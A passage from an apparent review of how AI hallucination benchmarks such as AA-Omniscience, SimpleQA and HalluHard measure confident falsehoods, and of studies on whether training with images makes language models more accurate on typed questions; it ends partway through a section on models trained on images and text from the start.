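The four views make predictions about different kinds of error, so a test is relevant to a view only if it measures the kind that view addresses. Questions about common misconceptions, for example, reveal little about how often a model invents birthdays. Published "hallucination rates" also measure different things. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a rate of 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a leaderboard for summarizing documents, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their source. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested a version of the same model on hard factual questions with no document to consult, and found that it guessed so often that they called its factual output unreliable.

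### Misconceptions and short factual questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA* in 2021 to test whether models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. One of its 817 questions is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" A model trained on popular writing may falsely answer that you will get arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. They attribute this to larger models being better at imitating human writing, including its mistakes.

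TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, because its questions and answers have been online for five years and training on feedback has made models less likely to repeat well-known misconceptions. It was also never a good measure of invented details. It tests popular misconceptions, which appear many times in the training text, whereas models tend to invent details when the facts appear there rarely or not at all.

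OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), on which Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, tests more obscure facts. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a date, that should not change over time. Most questions were included only if at least one OpenAI model answered them incorrectly. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. This makes little difference to the result for o4-mini, which got 76.8% wrong, but if a cautious model got only 5% wrong, faulty questions could account for more than half of its apparent errors. Google DeepMind's SimpleQA Verified (2025) is a set of 1,000 of the questions that removes duplicates, corrects wrong reference answers and balances topics better.

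### Long answers and conversations

Short answers are easy to grade, but people often ask chatbots for explanations that contain dozens of claims. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a biography written by a model into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. A biography with one false date gets partial credit under this method, where a right-or-wrong grade would fail it, but a model can raise its score by writing only two or three safe sentences.

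Google DeepMind's *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) therefore also rewards length. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, and a reader wants about K facts, then

precision P = S/(S + N)

recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

score = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose K is 64. An answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones has a precision of 80%, a recall of 62.5% and a score of 70%. An answer with five supported claims and no errors scores about 14%, and a model that abstains scores zero. The measure therefore ranks the answer with ten unsupported claims highest, which may suit someone gathering ideas but not someone checking a drug's side effects.

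Checking so many claims by hand is expensive, so the researchers had a language model split the answers into individual claims and check each one with Google Search. Its ratings matched those of human raters on 72% of claims. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged the model correct in 76.

*HalluHard* (2026) checks models' factual claims in conversations. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research or programming and continues with follow-up questions. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up the cited material, including full papers, to check whether it exists and supports the claim. The strongest system in the original experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% without search.

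Web search helped a lot in that case, but it prevents some errors better than others. A model that can search is less likely to invent a court case, because it can find a real one. It can still cite the real case for something the judges never held, and such errors remained common in the experiments even with search. HalluHard is partly a test of faithfulness, since a claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it.

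### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is the most useful of these tests for studying guessing, because it reports wrong answers separately from abstentions and covers the newest models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics across business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

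Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to write questions from authoritative sources and to revise or remove bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has more than one correct answer, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the documentation for a version of Python was last modified. The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The results therefore do not estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use, where many questions are much easier.

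Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

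If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, then

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, rather than by the total number of questions.

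Suppose a model answers 57% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 86%. It gives wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, which is about 37% of all the questions, and abstains or gives a partially correct answer on the other 6%. Its net score is 57 − 37 = 20. Among the answers graded simply as correct or incorrect, about 39% are wrong (37/94). The hallucination rate is much higher because it excludes the questions the model answered correctly.

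Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) deducts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score if the guess is more likely right than wrong, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. It reports that all but three models at launch gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a model that abstained on every question, scoring zero, would have ranked fourth out of 36. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

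Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the benchmark on 27 October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. It now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader, whereas Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The formulas are the same. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the company warns against comparing the two versions directly.

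### The newest scores

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table compares it with three models whose scores appear in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The reasoning setting, shown in brackets, controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above. The last column shows what each model would have scored if each wrong answer had subtracted nine points instead of one.

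| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score | Score at a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 | about 30 |

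Because of rounding, Fable's hallucination rate is uncertain by about six points either way, but it is clearly far above Google's. OpenAI's newest models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%, although only Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, has a rate of 55%.

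The best model therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With a penalty of one point, Fable 5.2 is well ahead. With a penalty of three, Fable and the two Gemini models would all score between 42 and 44. With a penalty of nine, Argon would be first and Fable would do worse than a model that never answered. These scores are recalculated from answers already given, and a model that knew about the higher penalty might have abstained more. But Kalai and colleagues found that four earlier models guessed too often even when the question stated the penalty.

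Voss reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon without mentioning the reasoning setting. The figure matches the 4% that the benchmark's own page lists for Carbon at medium reasoning. Carbon's 58% accuracy was measured at high reasoning, where its hallucination rate is 11%, so it would be wrong to pair that accuracy with the 4.2% rate. The article's summary also says that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but the percentage applies only to the questions it failed to answer correctly. If Carbon got about half the questions right at medium reasoning, it gave wrong answers to about 2% of all questions.

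### More knowledge does not mean less guessing

Accuracy and hallucination rate often don't improve together. From Argon to Carbon, both at high reasoning, accuracy rose by 10 points and the hallucination rate nearly tripled. Both measures fell in an earlier change at Google, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly on the first version of the test, 5 points fewer than the older model. But Argon gave far fewer wrong answers, so its net score was 42, compared with the 33 that Artificial Analysis had recorded for the older model.

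A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku suit systems with a search tool, because a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can look up the missing information.

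Greater knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model much less likely to guess, as Anthropic's leading models show. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the original questions correctly in 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly on the new version, with a hallucination rate of about 57%. The share of all questions answered wrongly has fallen from about 31% to 12%, although the two versions use different questions. Most of that improvement must come from greater knowledge, because Fable 5.2 is no more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to abstain when it doesn't have the right answer.

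Part of the difference, however, comes from the formula, which divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. If a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on nine, its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then learns the answers to four of the questions it skipped, it gets 83 right and still gets 12 wrong, but its hallucination rate rises to 12/17, or 71%. It would also lose about a quarter of a point on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A hallucination rate can therefore rise without any increase in false answers, so researchers who study the effect of image training should also report the share of all questions answered wrongly.

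All four models in the table process images as well as text. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon take text, images, video and speech, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists text and images as Fable's inputs. Yet their hallucination rates on typed questions range from 4% to about 57%, so the ability to take images evidently doesn't determine how readily a model guesses. Video and sound don't clearly explain Google's low rates either, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a rate of about 49% on the first version, if its accuracy was 55% and its net score 33. The models also differ in size, text data and later training, and any of these could explain the gap. The incentive view fits these results well, since developers can reward abstention more or less strongly, but the scores don't show what Google changed.

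### Factual questions about images

*SimpleVQA* (2025) applies SimpleQA's format to images. It has about 2,000 questions in English and Chinese, each with an image and a short answer that a language model can grade. POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is present, but many SimpleVQA questions also require knowledge. For instance, a model may have to recognize a building and then give a fact about it. A single accuracy figure cannot show whether the model failed at recognition or recall. Adding the subject's name to the question, as Vo and colleagues did, helps separate the two.

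Google's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, tests models on both text and images, so their performance on the two can be compared. Its four parts measure how well a model answers factual questions from memory, answers questions using web search, stays faithful to a document, and answers questions about images. In the image part, an answer must include the essential facts and not contradict the picture or what is known about it.

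Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at launch, scored about 76% on the questions answered from memory and 46% on those about images. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were close on the search questions, at 78% and 75%, but much further apart on images, at 44% and 26%.

These differences show that a model's score on typed questions is a poor guide to its performance with photographs. They can't establish whether learning from images made any of the models less accurate, because the parts have different questions and grading rules. An answer that must contain several essential facts can fail in more ways than one that only has to give a date. Image questions also require the model to identify what is in the picture, and mistakes at this step caused most of the errors that Min and colleagues found.

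Even perfectly matched questions would measure only how much worse a model answers when it receives a question as an image instead of text. Image training has already shaped the weights that produce both answers, so measuring its effect still requires a version of the model that never trained on images.

### Bad answer keys, leaked questions and missing wording

Faulty questions distort results most for models that rarely make mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the reference answers to 50 of them are wrong. A careful model answers those 50 truthfully but is marked wrong, is marked correct on another 500, and abstains on the remaining 450. Its hallucination rate is 50/(50 + 450), or 10%, although it never said anything false. For a model with hundreds of real errors, the same 50 questions would make a much smaller relative difference.

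Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the first version of AA-Omniscience in September 2026 but 4% on version 1.1 a month later, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. The corrected questions are a plausible cause of Argon's drop, but the new questions, a change of grader or an update to Argon could also have contributed. The removal of easy questions cannot explain it, because Argon would have answered most of those correctly, and the hallucination rate excludes correct answers. If two cautious models were tested on different versions, an 11-point difference between them could come largely from the test.

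Graders also make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose their grading model because it matched human grading better than three alternatives did, but they used only that model to grade every answer. For some of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models to reduce any bias toward answers from a judge's own model family. This bias should be weaker when the grader only compares a short answer with a reference, though it still has to decide whether "25" is close enough to "24.8" to count as partially correct.

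Published questions bring a different risk, since they can end up in the training data of later models, and a model that has memorized the answers looks more knowledgeable than it is. The company therefore removed the 600 public questions from version 1.1 and keeps most of the new set private. On the new public sample it released, 86 models scored almost exactly as they did on the private questions (correlation 0.991). But the company had adjusted the sample to match the private set, so close agreement at launch is not strong evidence that nothing has leaked. If models released next year do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage would be the likely reason.

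These grades don't reflect how an answer is worded, which is their most important limitation for studying confident falsehoods. On AA-Omniscience, "not attempted" applies only when the model gives no answer. A model that replied "28.0, but I'm really not sure" to the coal question would get the same grade as one that replied "28.0". The hallucination rate counts both, although only the second is a confident falsehood. The questions also ask for short, exact answers, which leaves models little room to express doubt. To measure confidence as well, testers would have to let models answer in their own words and grade the hedging separately, as Kelly and colleagues did when models failed questions that are easy for people.

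The instructions matter too, as GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA showed. AA-Omniscience explicitly invites models to abstain, but few chatbot users say they prefer no answer to a wrong one, so a model may guess more often with them than on the test.

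## What happens when images are added to a trained language model

When a developer trains an existing language model on images, researchers can compare the new version with the original by asking both the same text-only questions. Any difference in the answers must come from the extra training. But that training includes text as well as images, so if the answers improve, the model may have learned from the images or only from the text that came with them.

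### The first claim that images improve truthfulness

In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made the first direct claim that image training makes language models more truthful. They followed LLaVA's late-fusion recipe, first training only the connector on 595,000 captioned images, then training the connector and the language model together on 80,000 of LLaVA's instructions. These were conversations about images, detailed descriptions, and questions that require some reasoning.

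Tu and colleagues did this with six small models. LLaMA-3B, LLaMA and LLaMA2 had only been pretrained, while Alpaca-3B, Vicuna and LLaMA2-chat were versions of these already tuned to follow instructions. Full tuning lets every weight in the language model change, whereas LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Before testing, the researchers removed the image encoder and the connector, which left ordinary text models.

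One of their tests was TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions. In its "mc2" version, the model receives several true and false answers to each question, and its score is the share of probability it gives to the true ones.

| Model | Before | After full tuning | After LoRA tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 34.6% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| Alpaca-3B | 34.2% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| LLaMA | 34.1% | 35.8% | – |
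| Vicuna | 47.0% | 35.8% | – |
| LLaMA2 | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA2-chat | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |

Tu and colleagues emphasize LLaMA2's rise from 38.9% to 46.0%, which put it slightly above LLaMA2-chat, a model Meta had tuned with more than a million human annotations. But LLaMA2-chat stayed ahead, 43.3% to 37.9%, when the models had to write their own answers. Vicuna, the most truthful of the six at the start, lost 11 points.

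Vicuna, which is LLaMA with further training on chatbot conversations, began 13 points ahead of LLaMA but fell to the same score, 35.8%, after full tuning of both models on the same 80,000 instructions. LLaMA2 and LLaMA2-chat began almost six points apart and finished within one. The new instructions seem to have largely replaced what earlier tuning had taught the models about such questions. If so, visual tuning raises the score of a model with no earlier tuning and lowers the score of one whose earlier tuning was better than the new.

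### The same text without the pictures

Tu and colleagues also trained models on the same instructions and answers without the images, and these models did nearly as well. Including the images raised scores by an average of 2.5 points across three versions of LLaMA2 and three measures, one of them a test of ethical judgment.

So most of the gain came from the text. Perception can't explain why the models in this comparison became better at rejecting misconceptions, because they learned to describe photographs they could not see. Tu and colleagues credit the quality of the instructions, though they argue that the text is good partly because it describes real scenes.

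The other 2.5 points may have come from the images teaching the model something about the world, or the images may only have prevented some harm from this particular text. A model that has to predict "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" without the photograph is being trained to guess, and supplying the photograph removes the need to guess. A comparison with equally good instructions that never mention a picture would help settle which explanation is right.

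The kind of text mattered too. With 20,000 examples of each kind, descriptions and reasoning questions generally helped more on TruthfulQA, while conversations helped more on the ethics test.

The journal version of the paper (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added newer models and found smaller effects. Models in the LLaMA3 series gained 0.6% on average. GPT-4V-turbo, which accepts images, beat the text-only GPT-4-turbo by about 1.6% on both truthfulness and ethics. On TruthfulQA, 1.6 points is about 13 questions, and the two commercial products may differ in more than their image training. The journal version still attributes the improvement to the quality of the instructions.

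Neither version shows whether the models invented fewer facts. In the multiple-choice test, a model only rates answers written by someone else, so the test doesn't measure whether it would hedge or abstain when writing its own.

### What visual tuning takes away

Full tuning also damaged other abilities. LLaMA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, fell from 36.8% to 27.7%, where guessing would give 25%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 75.1% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 1.7 points in the same training, so that benchmark alone would have suggested that the model had improved.

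LoRA avoided most of the damage. Tu and colleagues calculated that it lowered scores on five language tests by an average of only 0.17 points. The losses therefore came from how much the training changed the model, and a model can learn from images without them.

In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that the losses also depend on the original model and on the subject. They compared three later LLaVA models with the language models they were built on, using eight text-only reasoning tests. The one built on Mistral did worse than Mistral on seven of the tests, while the two built on Vicuna matched or beat Vicuna on most. All three did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and clearly better on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations.

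The grounding view predicts the improvement on CommonsenseQA, since photographs show a lot of everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. For each model, Ratzlaff and colleagues examined 20 questions that the image-trained version answered correctly and the original did not. They judged that a picture could show the relevant knowledge in 60% of these cases. For example, a photograph of a fountain would help answer the question of what people call a statue that shoots liquid. The other 40% included questions such as what someone has that causes them to commit murder.

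The 60% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If pictures could show the relevant knowledge for 60% of all CommonsenseQA questions, the improvement would be unrelated to what is visible. Ratzlaff and colleagues also didn't sort the questions that the models got wrong only after image training. Nor did they train a version on the same text without images, although training on text alone had accounted for most of the gain in *Sight Beyond Text*.

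A later experiment found the opposite on the same test. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) tuned two Llama models on mixtures of 186,000 examples each, varying the share without images. The mixtures with 6% and 25% of examples without images copy the proportions used by the developers of the models LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1. CosmosQA tests common sense about short passages.

| Examples without images | CommonsenseQA, 3B model | CosmosQA, 3B model | CommonsenseQA, 8B model | CosmosQA, 8B model |
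|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.2% | 76.7% |
| 6% | 58.4% | 47.6% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| 25% | 60.9% | 59.4% | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| 75% | 66.2% | 64.8% | 73.1% | 76.7% |

The models that saw the most photographs lost the most, though they should have gained the most if photographs taught common sense in general. Images may still have taught these models something that forgetting then hid, but that effect looks small, because the 3B model did about as well without images. It averaged 64.9% across the text tests after tuning with no images, against 64.5% for the best mixture and 55.1% for tuning on images only.

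The two studies used different starting models and different instructions, and either difference could explain why their CommonsenseQA results conflict. Ratzlaff and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, while the MLAN experiments started from models that had not learned to. Developers can limit the losses by mixing in text-only examples. They can also blend a small proportion of the original model's weights back in, which requires no further training. Ratzlaff and colleagues recovered most of what the Mistral version had lost this way.

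### Picturing a scene from words

Image training might also help with typed questions. A person asked about a shape or layout may picture it, and a model trained on images might do something similar. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested this in *A Failure of Imagination* with a problem that is easy to solve from a picture but hard to solve from text.

Each problem is a short computer program that draws rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time. A program for one rectangle and one trapezium has eight drawing commands in shuffled order, each with the coordinates of a line's two ends. The model has to say how many shapes of each kind the program draws and get both numbers right. In another version, it sees the finished drawing.

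Singh, He and Linzen compared Qwen 2.5 and Mistral's text model with the versions their developers had trained on images. The image-trained models did well when given the drawing, but when given the program they did about as badly as the text-only models, with or without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. LLaVA got 6% right even with the drawing, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

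They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the number of rectangles from a model's internal activity while it processed the program. Other probes measured how well that activity matched an image encoder's representation of the drawing. Both kinds did better than chance, so the models had represented something about the shapes. But the image-trained models' activity generally contained no more visual information than the text-only models' activity. The matching probes gave the same result with ordinary photographs and their captions.

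A further experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that text does not supply all the visual structure a language model can use. They made two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One saw a drawing, and the other read the program for it and learned to reproduce the first copy's internal state. Neither copy was told to count shapes, but the second got better at counting them from the program. It improved even with up to eight shapes, although its training drawings had no more than four. The improvement was modest when the prompt included worked examples.

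So the ability was attainable, but the developers' image training had not produced it. That training rewards a model for answering questions when a picture is present, but does not require the model to process typed words differently.

This is one artificial task, and it tests whether a model can work out a layout rather than recall a fact. A model could fail it completely and still have learned from photographs that most sheep are white. But the result weakens one argument for image training, that a model trained on images will also reason visually about text.

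### Rewards for visual tasks

Most of these experiments trained models to reproduce written answers, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers may transfer better. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes such a transfer.

The model began as Kimi K2, a text model with about a trillion parameters, and then trained on roughly 15 trillion further tokens of mixed text and images. After a round of text-only instruction tuning, its developers used reinforcement learning on visual tasks. The model had to locate and count objects, read charts and documents, and solve science problems that need a picture. Its scores on three text-only tests went up:

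| Test | Before visual reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The gains are small but appear on all three tests, which shows that visual training need not damage a model's use of language. But the images may not have caused the gains, because practice at solving science problems might help with other science problems whether or not they include a diagram. The comparison lacks a copy of the model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on text-only tasks. It also starts with a model that had already learned from images, so it measures only the effect of this last stage.

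The same report compares schedules for adding images to training while keeping the total amounts of image and text data fixed. Text knowledge was 45.5% when images made up a tenth of the data from the beginning, and 43.1% when they made up half of the data in the last fifth of training. Adding images early therefore seems to leave a model with more text knowledge than adding them late. Every run included images, so the comparison doesn't show whether text knowledge would have been higher without them.

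*Kimi K2.5* also suggests that visual reinforcement learning improved calibration by "reducing uncertainty" on questions that resemble counting or reading text from images. This claim bears most directly on confident falsehoods, but the paper gives no figures for it. Less uncertainty is not the same as better calibration, since a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Scientific papers as pictures

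A fairer comparison gives two copies of a model the same material, one as text and the other as images. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a large collection of scientific PDFs. One copy trained on text that a program had extracted from the files, and the other on images of the pages. Both copies also trained on the same ordinary text and then received the same instruction tuning.

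This training made the model predict the page itself, patch by patch, whereas most image training computes the loss on text only. A frozen encoder turned each nonblank patch into a vector. The model predicted the next vector from the patches so far, and the loss was low if the prediction resembled the right patch's vector more than it resembled others in the same batch.

The researchers tested four models on text-only questions. These are the scores on two of the four tests:

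| Model | MMLU-Pro: before | Extracted text | Page images | GPQA: before | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 47.2 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 27.5 | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 |

The page images beat the extracted text in all 16 comparisons, although some margins were under half a point. They used about 20 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the text. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 are language-only models, so the benefit did not depend on earlier image training.

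This is the best evidence among these experiments that a trained language model can learn something from images that helps it answer typed questions. It fits a modest version of the grounding view, in which images help because text leaves information out. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage was greatest on material full of figures, equations and tables, and that the two methods did about equally well when most of the content was in words.

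But the text lacked some information partly because extraction programs can garble equations or drop diagrams. If someone had typed the equations correctly and described each diagram in words, the copy that read text might have matched the other copy. The incentive view predicts that it would, because on that view the facts matter and the format doesn't. The experiment cannot decide between the two views because the copy that read text never received the missing information in any form.

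The images are also scientific pages whose meaning is mostly in words and symbols. Zhang and colleagues say it remains open whether the method would work with natural images or video, the data that the grounding view mainly concerns. The four tests measure how often a model answers hard problems correctly and don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

### One fact typed, spoken and printed

In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) kept the information constant and changed only its form. In their main experiment, a model learned facts about 200 authors from 4,000 questions and answers. The authors were invented, so the model could not have learned about them earlier.

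Each question appeared in three forms, or views: ordinary text, a recording by a synthetic voice, and an image of the question in black letters on a white background. The answer was always the same typed text. The researchers used Qwen3-Omni, which accepts text, sound and images, and trained only a small set of added weights in its language model. Afterward they asked typed questions in new wording, so that a model that had only memorized the original phrasing would do badly.

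The score was recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that appear in the same order in the model's answer.

| Training | Recall without speech and images | With both, equal weight | With both, adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original typed questions | 42.3% | 50.7% | 57.5% |
| Original questions and one paraphrase of each | 54.6% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

Adaptive weighting gives the most weight to the view with the highest loss. If the loss is 1 for text, 1 for speech and 2 for the image, the image gets about 58% of the weight early in training and nearly all of it by the end.

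The speech and images raised recall by 15.2 points, although they contained no new facts. Paraphrasing raised it by 12.3 points, and did better than speech and images when these had equal weight. Combining the two methods raised recall by 31.6 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. Variety alone isn't enough, since adding random noise to the typed questions left recall at 42.4%.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues explain the result by dividing what a model learns from a question into two parts. One part is the fact itself, which helps however the question is asked. The other is tied to surface features, such as the exact wording or the look of the printed letters. A model that sees a question in only one form can improve by relying on surface features. When it sees several forms, learning the fact is more efficient because it helps with all of them.

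Their formula for this is

ν = 1 − (1 − ρ)/(1 + Π)

where:

- ν, the transfer ratio, is the improvement on a reworded question divided by the improvement on the original, measured by the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer;
- ρ is the share of the original wording's surface effect that carries over to the new wording, from 0 to 1;
- Π measures how poorly surface features alone could serve all the views at once. If the views have no surface features in common, it is the sum of 1/σ² over the views, where σ² is the strength of each view's surface effect.

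Suppose σ² is 1 for every view and ρ is 0.2. With typed questions only, Π is 1 and ν is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6. With text, speech and images, Π is 3 and ν is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. If training makes the correct answer 100 times as likely for the original question, it makes the correct answer to a reworded question about 16 times as likely (100 to the power 0.6) with typed questions only, and about 40 times as likely (100 to the power 0.8) with text, speech and images.

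A new view helps less if it resembles an old one. Adding one view to the typed question raises ν from 0.6 to 0.73 if the two have unrelated surface features, but only to 0.66 if those features have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

The formula assumes that each example's effect on the weights does not change during training, and that the part of that effect concerning the fact carries over fully to a reworded question. Real training only approximates this. Partway through training, the weight changes for two versions of the same question had an average similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.01 for questions about different facts. This supports the idea that rewordings share part of their effect, but not the exact formula.

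The formula does not require an image. A paraphrase is also a new view, so several paraphrases might help as much as speech and images together. The researchers tried only one paraphrase per question, but added two views when they used speech and images. The small lead of speech and images over paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that they offer something paraphrases cannot.

The images also show text rather than scenes. A picture of the sentence "Where was this author born?" doesn't show the author or the town. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether perception makes a model more accurate, and its success lends little support to the grounding view. It fits the incentive view better, because a real network may need to be trained on a fact several times before it learns it, and here the repetitions could be text, speech or images of text.

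The method also worked with four text-only models. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attached speech and image encoders, trained with all three views, and then removed the encoders. Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 42.3% to 60.7%, and the other three models gained 14 to 21 points.

In another experiment, researchers taught Qwen3-Omni 1,000 altered facts, such as that Ulysses Colles, a group of hills on Mars, is on the Moon. After text-only training, the model scored 95.2% when they repeated the original questions in text, but only 4.9% when they showed it the same questions as images. So a model may be unable to use what it learned through one kind of input when it is questioned through another, even when both lead into the same language model. Training with all three views raised the image score to 99.5%.

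The method also raised the score on reworded typed questions from 61.8% to 87.0%. These answers were false by design, so the method evidently helps a model learn its training data whether or not it is true. Using it on text with errors would probably make a model repeat those errors more reliably.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test abstention. Every training question had a definite answer, so the model had no examples of declining to answer. Recall can't substitute for such a test, because "I don't know" scores little or nothing, while a false answer may score high. If the correct answer is "She was born in Lisbon", then "She was born in Madrid" matches four of the five words and scores 80%.

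The paper's examples include a mistake of this kind. When asked about the invented author Evelyn Desmet, the model trained only on typed questions correctly gave her genre as dystopian fiction. The model trained with all three views and adaptive weighting gave it as science fiction, with no sign of doubt.

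## What happens when a model learns from images and text from the start

Adding images to a finished language model tests what a model can learn from them after training on an enormous amount of text. The model may already have learned from text most of what photographs could show, and the new training may overwrite some of what it learned. Training on text and images together from the start avoids both problems, but researchers also need a matching model trained without images for comparison.

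Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of training on images and text from the start, because the models also differ in size, text data and later training. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to comparing published models, even for the narrower question of which way of processing images works best.

An experimenter comparing a text-only model with one trained on text and images has to decide what to hold fixed. One option is to give both models the same text and add captioned images for the second, which tests whether the extra data helps but also gives that model more training. Another is to keep the total computation equal by replacing some of the text with captioned images, which tests whether the images are a better use of computation than the text they replace. A third is to give both models the same text,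 captions included, and blank out the pictures for one of them, which tests whether the pictures themselves matter.

### The same text, with images added

In their July 2026 study, Wu and colleagues trained 24 models from scratch. All of them learned from 250 billion tokens of text, and to this the researchers added 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of multimodal data, which consisted of captioned images and web documents with pictures in them. The models came in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. (Each layer contains 128 small networks and uses eight of them for any one token, so the active parameters are only part of the total.)

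Average scores on 16 text-only tests hardly changed when multimodal data was added. The largest models averaged 44.8% with no multimodal data and 45.5%, 45.2% and 46.0% with increasing amounts of it. For the smallest models, all four averages were between 22.3% and 22.8%. The slight rise at the largest size isn't evidence that images helped, because the models given multimodal data also trained for longer.

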